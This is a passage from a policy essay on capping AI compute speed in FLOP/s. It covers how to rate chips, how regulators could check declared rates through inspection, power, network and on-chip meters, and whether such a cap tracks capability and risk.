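A single GB300 chip therefore rates about 0.42 WT. AMD (2026) lists export ratings for its EPYC 9005 server processors that range from 0.392 WT for the slowest model to 5.391 WT for the fastest. By this measure, one of Nvidia's fastest AI chips is roughly equal to the slowest processor in that series. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list has a threshold of 24 WT in an entry on software for fast computers. Eight H100s are well over that threshold, but eight of the GB300's chips rate only 3.3 WT.

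### What a rule has to state

When the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced APP, it wanted a rating that was easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and able to produce a single number for a given computer. Its guide explains that under the previous formula, CTP, experts had difficulty agreeing on the right value even when they had the manufacturer's confidential data. For two competent people to reach the same number for an AI service, a rule has to state:

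- How to count an operation. This includes whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two, whether integers count and whether skipped multiplications count.
- Which number format to use, or how much weight each format gets.
- Where each chip's speed comes from. The rule should require the exact version of the chip and say which published figure applies. It also has to deal with capacity that the manufacturer can unlock later for a fee. APP rates a computer as shipped and requires a new calculation after an upgrade.
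- Whether the limit applies to peak or achieved speed. For achieved speed, the rule also needs a measuring method, an averaging period and a way to treat errors.
- Which calculations belong to one system. In the example, the answer could be one conversation, a group of agents or everything the operator runs.
- What makes separate machines count together, such as a shared building, owner, network or job. If the test is network speed, the rule has to say whether that means one cable or all the cables between two machines, and whether links between cities count.
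- How to combine the machines' speeds, for example by adding them in full or applying a discount.
- Whether to include spare chips, chips under repair and chips that the operator rents to someone else.
- Whether a rate exactly equal to the threshold is allowed.
- Who has to do the calculation, and for what date. The 2024 proposal would have required quarterly notifications that included clusters a company planned to acquire within the next six months, so the operator in the example might have had to declare its Blackwells before they arrived.

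## Checking a declared rate from outside

An operator controls the counters and logs behind its own estimate, so a regulator or a rival state will want other evidence. Suppose a company declares a cluster of 10,000 H100s with a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It also says the chips average 20 percent of that peak, or about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and don't share work with machines elsewhere. The table shows which of these claims each method can check.

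| Method | Peak rate | Achieved rate | System boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip counts | Upper bound for each owner, if the records are complete | Only that it is below the peak | Ownership, but not shared work |
| On-site inspection | Nearly exact | No | Location and wiring |
| Power and cooling | Rough estimate, if the chip is known | Loose bound | No |
| Network measurements | No | No | Which machines exchange data, and how much |
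| Reports from the chip | Yes, if the chip proves its identity | Yes, if the report is trustworthy | Only if chips also report their connections |
| Rerunning declared work | No | Lower bound | Which model and inputs produced an output |

### Counting chips

New chips are easiest to count at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC alone makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If inspectors track every chip from the factory to its owner, they can calculate each owner's peak rate.

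Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI, which located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites. It had more success with ownership and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

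Ownership records are enough to check a cap on all the chips a company owns, but checking a cap on each cluster also requires knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would have a peak of 9.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about ten times Aguirre's cap, so sales records alone can't show that nobody has exceeded it.

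### Visiting the data center

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

Inspection is the most precise check on peak speed, as long as the inspector records the exact version of each chip. Inspecting a random sample is usually enough. If 1 percent of the chips differ from the declaration, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

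The rated speed comes from the manufacturer, which could be colluding with the operator, especially if both are in the same country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the chips with known reference chips or, for more precision, removing a chip's layers and scanning its circuits.

Inspectors can also follow the cables to see which machines form a cluster. But they learn little about the achieved rate, which may change as soon as they leave.

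### Converting power into speed

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s works out at one kilowatt per chip. An inspector who reads 10 MW on the company's electricity meter can estimate the peak rate:

10 MW ÷ 1 kW per chip × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip = 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

This works only if the inspector knows which chips are inside. The table applies the same 10 MW to newer chips, assuming for illustration that each Blackwell needs 2 kW and each Rubin 3 kW, including supporting equipment. The last column weights operations by bit length, as TPP does.

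| Chip | Chips on 10 MW | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 8-bit peak (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 9.9 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 5,000 | 1.25 × 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 12,600 |
| Rubin | 3,300 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 5.8 × 10^19 | 29,500 |

If an inspector assumed the chips were H100s but they were Blackwells, the estimate would be about 20 percent too low. If they were Rubins, the true rate, measured by TPP, would be almost three times the estimate. The ratio of the true rate to the estimate is the ratio of the chips' speeds divided by the ratio of their power needs, so if a Rubin needed only 2 kW, the true rate would be more than four times the estimate. Even if the inspector knew the chip, the true rate could exceed the estimate, because chips do more operations per joule at lower clock speeds and an operator could run more of them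 on the same power supply.

Power is a worse guide to the achieved rate. Baker and colleagues write that there is "no simple way" to deduce a chip's rate of computation from power measurements. In principle, an inspector could multiply the power at each moment by the chip's operations per joule and add up the results, but that efficiency depends on the number format, the clock speed, the temperature and how much data the chip moves.

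Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. It varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) with 8-bit integers to 19.5 with 32-bit numbers. An A100 drawing 250 watts could therefore be performing between 13 trillion and 318 trillion operations per second. Most of the variation comes from the number format. If the inspector knows that the chip is using 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 114 trillion and 227 trillion.

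Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much undeclared work a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, so the reading alone gave almost no assurance. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including the right to rerun declared work, it fell to 0.059 times that full speed. If the same ratio held for the example company's H100s, the undeclared work could reach about 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 6 percent of the cluster's peak but 29 percent of its declared average.

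Electrical measurements are better at identifying the kind of work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work on one Nvidia H200 with 97 percent accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared an H200's current with recordings of its declared work. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods that contained undeclared training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

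This could help to check a claim that a cluster only runs finished models, but not a claim about how fast it runs them. Both experiments used a single chip. If an inspector monitored 10,000 chips separately, and each produced false alarms as often as Kimpson's chip did, the inspector would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

### Which thresholds are visible from outside

A large data center needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size and visible in satellite photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an analysis by Joshua Clymer in which a classifier found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. They conclude that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 MW and may fail below it. They acknowledge that this conclusion rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

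Electricity records have a similar limit because smaller loads are common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Many ordinary businesses also draw 0.1 MW around the clock.

The next table converts the proposed thresholds to power, using the same assumptions as before and weighting operations by bit length.

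| Threshold | With H100s | With Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre's cap) | 101 MW | 34 MW |
| 10^19 FLOP/s (cap in *A Narrow Path*) | 10 MW | 3.4 MW |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (Aguirre's reporting threshold) | 1 MW | 0.34 MW |
| 16 H100-equivalents (draft treaty) | 0.016 MW | 0.005 MW |

With today's chips, a cluster at Aguirre's cap would be well above the minimum size satellites can detect, but this depends on how the law counts operations. If it counted raw operations in the chip's fastest format, 2,900 Rubins would reach 10^20 operations per second while drawing about 9 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a government hid a site, other states couldn't fully rule out a cluster of even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one that large would be difficult.

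A cluster of sixteen H100s draws less than a six-hundredth of the power that satellites can reliably detect, so nobody could enforce the draft treaty's threshold by searching for buildings. Enforcement would depend on counting chips, and a million untraced H100s could form 62,500 such clusters. The problem should be worst when the treaty begins, because if inspectors track every new chip from then on, they only have to find the chips that already existed.

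### Network measurements

Network devices can check the claim that a cluster works alone. Baker and colleagues describe taps that intercept the data passing between chips, so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned equipment around the chip.

A simpler bandwidth meter records only how much data passes. The United Nations brief notes that such meters, like power meters, could detect tampering and report remotely, but can't show what the chips are calculating. Low traffic between two sites limits how closely they can be cooperating, but heavy traffic doesn't prove that they form one AI system, since one may be sending backups to the other.

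Inspectors could also limit the traffic instead of interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones. If each chip writes 1,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token, the group needs about 4 megabits per second for its answers. At that speed, the group could still serve customers, but sending 200 gigabytes of training adjustments would take four and a half days. This limit would separate groups for training far more effectively than the 25-gigabit threshold in the draft treaty, but it would do much less to separate agents that cooperate by exchanging short texts.

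### Rerunning a sample

An inspector can ask for the model, inputs and outputs of some randomly chosen jobs and run them again on a cluster that both sides trust. The rerun shows whether the declared model produces the declared output and how many operations that takes. If the output doesn't match, the company may have used a different model or produced part of the output with another system.

Rerunning a thousandth of the example company's work would occupy about ten H100s at the same efficiency. The inspector would need the same type of chip and would have to control small random differences in its calculations. Baker and colleagues think this is possible at low cost for inference.

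A sample confirms only work that the company declared. To look for other work, Baker and colleagues compare the declared operations with the time the chips were running:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

In 30 days, the company's chips run for 7.2 million chip-hours, and the company declares about 5.1 × 10^24 operations. If the inspector assumes that such work normally reaches 25 percent utilisation, the declared operations account for 5.8 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.4 million chip-hours would be enough for 2 × 10^24 operations at 40 percent utilisation, which is twice the draft treaty's training limit.

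The company may have done nothing wrong, since its software may be less efficient than the inspector assumed. Assuming 20 percent utilisation would account for every hour, but would let the company hide undeclared work if its software were more efficient than that. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping honest operators reach it, perhaps with payment for the technology they gain.

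### Chips that report or limit their own rate

A meter on the chip would measure the achieved rate directly. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) ranks the existing counters as the weakest option against a dishonest owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

Ansari describes two stronger designs. James Petrie, a hardware researcher, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit has an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates, and the circuit stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) instead puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. This processor monitors all instructions and data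 going in or out, and can count operations without double-counting.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that a fast-networked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would send measurements to a remote "governor" whose permission it needs to keep computing. The owner would report its total computation to a national agency and later to an international one, which would eventually also receive reports directly from the hardware. Aguirre thinks software and firmware updates could meet many of the requirements on existing chips, but that a robust system would need new hardware.

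The scheme doesn't specify how much computation each permission covers. To enforce a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, the governor could issue hourly permissions for 3.6 × 10^23 operations each. The length of a permission would then be the averaging period. Shorter permissions would limit bursts but make the cluster more dependent on its connection to the governor.

The governor also needs data on which chips are working together, because a chip that stays within its own limit can't detect whether 100,000 others are running the same job.

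Other proposals slow a chip down instead of stopping it. Under one licensing design that Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. The example company's 10,000 chips would then match the performance of 100 H100s, which is still six times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

### What exists today

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists those most relevant to a speed limit.

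| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection, cloud billing records, trade data, coarse power monitoring |
| Near term | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location, external limits on cluster networks |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant meters on chips, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
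| Speculative | Network limits built into chips, training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

The deployable methods mostly check peak speed. An independent meter for achieved speed still needs research, so a government that wanted a verifiable limit soon would have to base it on peak speed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

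The ratings are Ansari's own judgements, based on published work, and experts disagree widely. In the United Nations brief, estimates of what it would take to build hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Objections to outside checks

Companies may object that monitoring would reveal trade secrets, and governments may object that even the location or size of a cluster is sensitive. Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors could read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, and analyse confidential data only on computers that both sides trust. The owner could check a random sample of the meters for hidden functions. These precautions matter most when inspectors rerun jobs, because the model itself must be on the inspectors' computer.

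It is also hard to secure a meter inside a chip that the operator owns. Ansari notes that the H100's security features do not protect it against physical attack, but argues that protection only has to make cheating cost more than complying and, against governments, leave evidence that inspectors can find. Tampering with thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a government. But a flaw introduced during design or manufacturing could affect every chip of that type, so rival states would need to examine the designs and sample the finished chips.

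Another objection to a mechanism that can switch chips off remotely is that it could give the countries that make chips power over everyone else's data centers. One proposal would require approval from a majority of a chosen group of governments, but Ansari finds no detailed design for such a system.

Older chips lack these mechanisms, and their owners may keep using them for years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Until then, inspectors could use external power meters and network taps. The draft treaty would also require operators to switch off hardware that inspectors can't verify. Older chips will matter less as faster ones replace them. Measured by TPP, one million Rubins equal nearly nine million H100s, so a meter built into new chips could cover most of the world's computing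 power long before it covered most of the chips.

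## Whether the rate tracks what a limit is meant to restrain

Confirming that a cluster never exceeds 10^20 operations per second is useful only if AI above that speed is more dangerous than AI below it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes computation as a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk", but either proxy could be weak.

### How much work a cluster can do

Sastry and co-authors argued in 2024 that computing hardware suits regulation because it is detectable, excludable (governments can keep it from people) and quantifiable. Aguirre compares it to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make. These properties make a limit enforceable, but they don't show that the limit would make anyone safer.

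The better argument for a speed limit is that it caps how much AI work an operator can do. On a cluster at 10^20 FLOP/s, the example model with 100 billion active parameters can process at most 500 million tokens per second. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) estimates that a model needs about 7 tokens per second to keep up with human thought. At that pace, the cluster could run about 71 million copies of the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a comparable estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

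The rate matters for harms that grow with quantity, such as spam, mass hacking attempts and the sudden replacement of workers. It is a poor measure of how capable each copy of a model is. The total computation used in training has some connection with capability. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues write in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that it corresponds to performance, "with occasional surprising leaps". A cluster's speed has no such connection, because the same cluster can run a weak model or a strong one.

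### Better algorithms

A fixed limit permits more capable AI every year because better methods and data get more capability from each operation. Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely.

A 2024 paper by Ho and co-authors found that the training computation needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the fall at about sixfold a year. Its paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), checks the result by looking for newer models that match older ones with less training computation. These comparisons give reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

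*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training computation for their capability, and finds that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Unlike the 2024 paper, it includes improvements made after the main training run. It may overstate progress if developers have tuned newer models to do well on the benchmarks. Some newer models also reason for longer before they answer, which moves part of the computation from training to inference.

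A speed limit counts the computation used in inference, but all these estimates are about training. The computation needed to run a model may fall more slowly. If a developer cuts training computation sixfold by reducing parameters and training tokens equally, each falls by a factor of the square root of six, or about 2.4, and so does the computation per token when the model runs.

The table shows how far a regulator would have to lower a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s over three years to keep the permitted amount of AI work constant. The figures in the middle column apply if the compute needed to run a model falls by the same factor as the compute needed to train it, and those in the last column apply if it falls by the square root of that factor.

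| Yearly fall in training computation | Cap after three years, equal fall | Cap after three years, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and co-authors) | 3.7 × 10^18 (3,700 H100s) | 1.9 × 10^19 (19,500 H100s) |
| 6 times (Epoch AI) | 4.6 × 10^17 (470 H100s) | 6.8 × 10^18 (6,900 H100s) |
| 16 times (MIRI, low) | 2.4 × 10^16 (25 H100s) | 1.6 × 10^18 (1,600 H100s) |
| 60 times (MIRI, high) | 4.6 × 10^14 (half an H100) | 2.2 × 10^17 (220 H100s) |

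Aguirre says an international agency could address this problem by lowering the cap. The agency would need to know when to lower it and by how much. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests giving models a broad set of capability tests and lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less computation than before. The choice of test would matter a great deal. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that one well-known estimate of progress could vary about tenfold depending on whether the performance threshold was easy or difficult.

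Lowering the cap also becomes harder each time. Operators would have to switch off chips they bought legally, and clusters of a few hundred chips are too small for satellites to detect reliably. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he accepts that at that pace a limit on the most capable systems wouldn't be useful for long.

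MIRI would also restrict the research. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a list of approved algorithms for monitored training runs. Developers could use methods that existed before the agreement, but not ones discovered later. Any limit on computation would then weaken more slowly if governments could enforce the ban, but new methods are much easier to hide than chips.

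AI systems may also start to improve AI algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if software improvements alone can sustain this process, hardware constraints won't prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. A limit on calculations per second would still restrict how many AI systems an operator could run on this research at once, but it is unclear whether that would slow the process enough to matter.

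### Small models that outperform large ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". One of her examples is Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. An operator at 10^20 FLOP/s could process about 280 million tokens per second with BLOOM, or 6.3 billion with Aya 23, which is 22 times as many.

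Hooker also points out that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, appear in models far below the training thresholds in law. She expects developers to exploit any measure that regulators leave vague. Under a speed limit, they could exploit the differences between peak and achieved speed and between 4-bit and 16-bit operations.

The usual reply is that a threshold only has to pick out systems that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe such thresholds as a way to identify models of potential concern. Pistillo and colleagues call them a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

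This argument is a good defence of a reporting threshold, such as Aguirre's 10^18 FLOP/s. If a harmless system exceeds the threshold, the operator files a report and the regulator takes no further action. The argument is much weaker as a defence of a prohibition at 10^20 FLOP/s, because nobody examines the system before the law forbids it. A prohibition needs some evidence that systems above the limit are usually too dangerous to run, or that the danger is serious enough to justify banning many harmless ones.

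Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine several measures into a risk index. A percentile could work well for deciding whom to inspect, but it would be a poor basis for a cap on speed, because the permitted speed would rise whenever companies built faster clusters.

### A limit that depends on use

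Ord has a different objection to thresholds based on training. He roughly estimates that using ten times as much computation at inference improves a model as much as using about five times (10^0.7) as much in its initial training. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference computation would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP. Many techniques for using extra inference computation stop helping well before it reaches 10,000 times the usual amount, though developers are improving them quickly.

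Ord argues that the obvious solution, counting inference too, would make a threshold depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. The same model might be legal for short answers and illegal for long ones, and a regulator who approved it couldn't know which kind its users would want.

A limit on peak speed partly avoids this difficulty, because it applies to a cluster, whose peak speed doesn't depend on its users. It also constrains extra reasoning. If an operator already at the cap gives each task 100 times as much inference, it can handle only 1 percent as many tasks, or must handle each one more slowly. But the operator can still give all its capacity to one very important task. The limit therefore restricts widespread use of highly capable AI more than occasional use.

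### Memory and connections

Memory and slow links can limit a system before arithmetic does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) mentions an extreme case, in which the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the connections in a brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate them at every step. That much data would fill the main memory of 125,000 H100s.

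In such cases, a peak-based limit is stricter than necessary. It also does not account for fast memory, which can make each copy of a model run many times faster.

### Where the numbers come from

Aguirre calls his figure of 10^20 FLOP/s a starting point, "adjustable as appropriate", and does not derive it in the chapter where he proposes it. He explains the accompanying training cap of 10^27 FLOP only by saying that it exceeds the compute used to train any system so far and that a better understanding of AI might justify a different number.

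His earlier essay, the February 2024 version of *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, did give reasons for a much lower figure, using 10^16 FLOP/s as an example of a speed limit for a neural network. Aguirre estimated that GPT-4 needed 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, and noted that this matched rough estimates for the human brain. He added that running at 10^16 FLOP/s for thirty years comes to about 10^25 operations, similar to the total used to train GPT-4.

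The estimate rests on two leaked figures. One is that GPT-4 needed about 128 Nvidia A100 chips to run at a satisfactory speed. Those chips have a combined peak of 3.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but they could presumably serve many users at once, and they would rarely have run near their peak.

The other figure, 560 trillion operations per token, is almost certainly wrong. At two operations per parameter, it implies that GPT-4 has 280 trillion active parameters. Aguirre cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4's training, enough to train a model of that size on only 12 billion tokens, which is far too few for a large language model. The correct figure was probably 560 billion operations per token. GPT-4 would then need only about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to keep up with a person, which would no longer match the brain.

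With this correction, 10^16 FLOP/s is enough to run about 2,500 copies of GPT-4 at human speed, and 10^20 is enough for 25 million. A limit at either rate would not keep AI at a pace that people can supervise, which was one of the essay's reasons for a speed limit. A cap on a whole cluster can't prevent AI from outpacing people, because even a single H100 can run a model with 8 billion parameters at about 200 tokens per second, thirty times Aguirre's figure for human thought.

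### Comparisons with the human brain

Carlsmith investigated how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He considered four methods:

- estimating the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
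- taking a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scaling up to the whole
- using the brain's energy consumption and the physical limits of computing to set an upper bound
- using the amount of communication within the brain as evidence of its capacity

He gave the most weight to the first method, which suggests that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough and put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He stressed that he isn't a neuroscientist and that experts have reached no consensus.

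*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) makes a lower guess, giving a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run human-level AI at human speed after some years of work on the algorithms. Aguirre rates that graphics card at 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

The next table divides the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s by each figure.

| Operations per second to match one brain | Human-level systems permitted by the cap |
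|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10 million |
| 3.3 × 10^14 (one gaming computer) | 300,000 |
| 10^15 (more likely than not enough) | 100,000 |
| 10^17 (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 1,000 |
| 10^21 (under 10 percent chance of needing more) | A tenth of one |

These estimates are good evidence against one possible defence of the cap, that 10^20 FLOP/s is too slow for human-level AI. By most of the estimates, someone with the right software could run thousands of such systems within the cap.

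Estimates of the brain's computation can't show that any speed is safe or that a cluster of a given speed is dangerous. Carlsmith estimates how much computation is enough to match the brain, and a better algorithm might need far less than the brain does. He put the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, 400 times the figure he thought was probably enough, but nobody had the software to run human-level AI on it. He also assumed that the computer would have all the memory and communication it needed.

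MIRI sets its limits deliberately low instead of trying to calculate a safe number, because "nobody knows" how much computation would produce a dangerous system. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. Its training limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the totals for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), although MIRI doesn't consider today's models dangerous in the relevant sense. It accepts that a limit set too low would forgo a huge amount of value. This is a more defensible way to choose a number than a comparison with the brain, but it persuades only people who already think dangerous systems may be close.

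### Existing clusters and the cap

In March 2025, xAI's Colossus data center had about 200,000 H100-class chips. Their combined peak was about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, twice Aguirre's cap. If they ran at 40 percent utilisation, their achieved rate was about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just under the cap.

Hardware now exceeds the cap by much more. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the largest known AI data centers had a total of 15.8 million H100-equivalents, which comes to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or about 156 times the cap. A single one-gigawatt site could power 500,000 Blackwells at 2 kilowatts each, with a 16-bit peak of 1.25 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With Rubins at 3 kilowatts each, its weighted peak would be about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

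A peak-based cap of 10^20 would therefore force the largest operators to shut down or divide hardware they already own. If the cap applied to each cluster separately, the owner of the gigawatt site could split its Blackwells into thirteen clusters and go on serving its chatbot's customers almost as before. A cap on everything the company owns would prevent this, but companies would fight it much harder. A cap of 10^22 would affect almost nobody today, but on Carlsmith's middle estimate it would permit ten million human-level systems.

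### Other kinds of limit

Governments could instead limit total training computation or the number of chips, or test what a model can do. The following table applies these three options and a speed limit to invented cases. The training limit is 10^27 FLOP, the speed limit is 10^20 FLOP/s at peak, the chip limit is 100,000, and the test is for dangerous capabilities in one copy of the model.

| Case | Training total | Speed | Chip count | Capability test |
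|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100s train one model for 20 months at 40 percent of peak | Over | Under | Under | Only once there is a model to test |
| 300,000 H100s run a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train | Under | Over | Over | May pass |
| 30,000 Rubins run the same model | Under | Over | Under | May pass |
| One server runs a small model specialised in virology | Under | Under | Under | May fail |

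Of the three hardware limits, only the training limit restrains a developer who is willing to take longer. It also comes closest to measuring a model's quality. But it doesn't cover anything that happens after training, as the second and third cases show.

A chip count is easy to check and avoids arguments about bit length and sparsity. It would also restrict an operator with many slow chips, whose combined memory may make them more useful than one would expect from their combined speed. But operators could get round it by buying newer chips, like the 30,000 Rubins in the table.

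Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, and they are the only way to catch a small specialised model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, according to Aguirre, and still outperforms people at its task. But a developer can test a model only after creating it, and MIRI prefers limits on computation because a dangerous system may be impossible to contain once it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests for particular dangers can't detect kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

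A model may be harmless when one copy works alone but disruptive when a million copies cooperate. A speed limit covers this risk, but tests of a single copy can easily miss it, and a tester with a small budget can't run a million copies. A regulator could combine speed limits with testing by raising a model's permitted speed in stages. For example, an operator might run a new model at up to 10^18 FLOP/s, have outside testers examine how its copies behave together, and get permission for 10^19 FLOP/s only if the testers find no serious problems.
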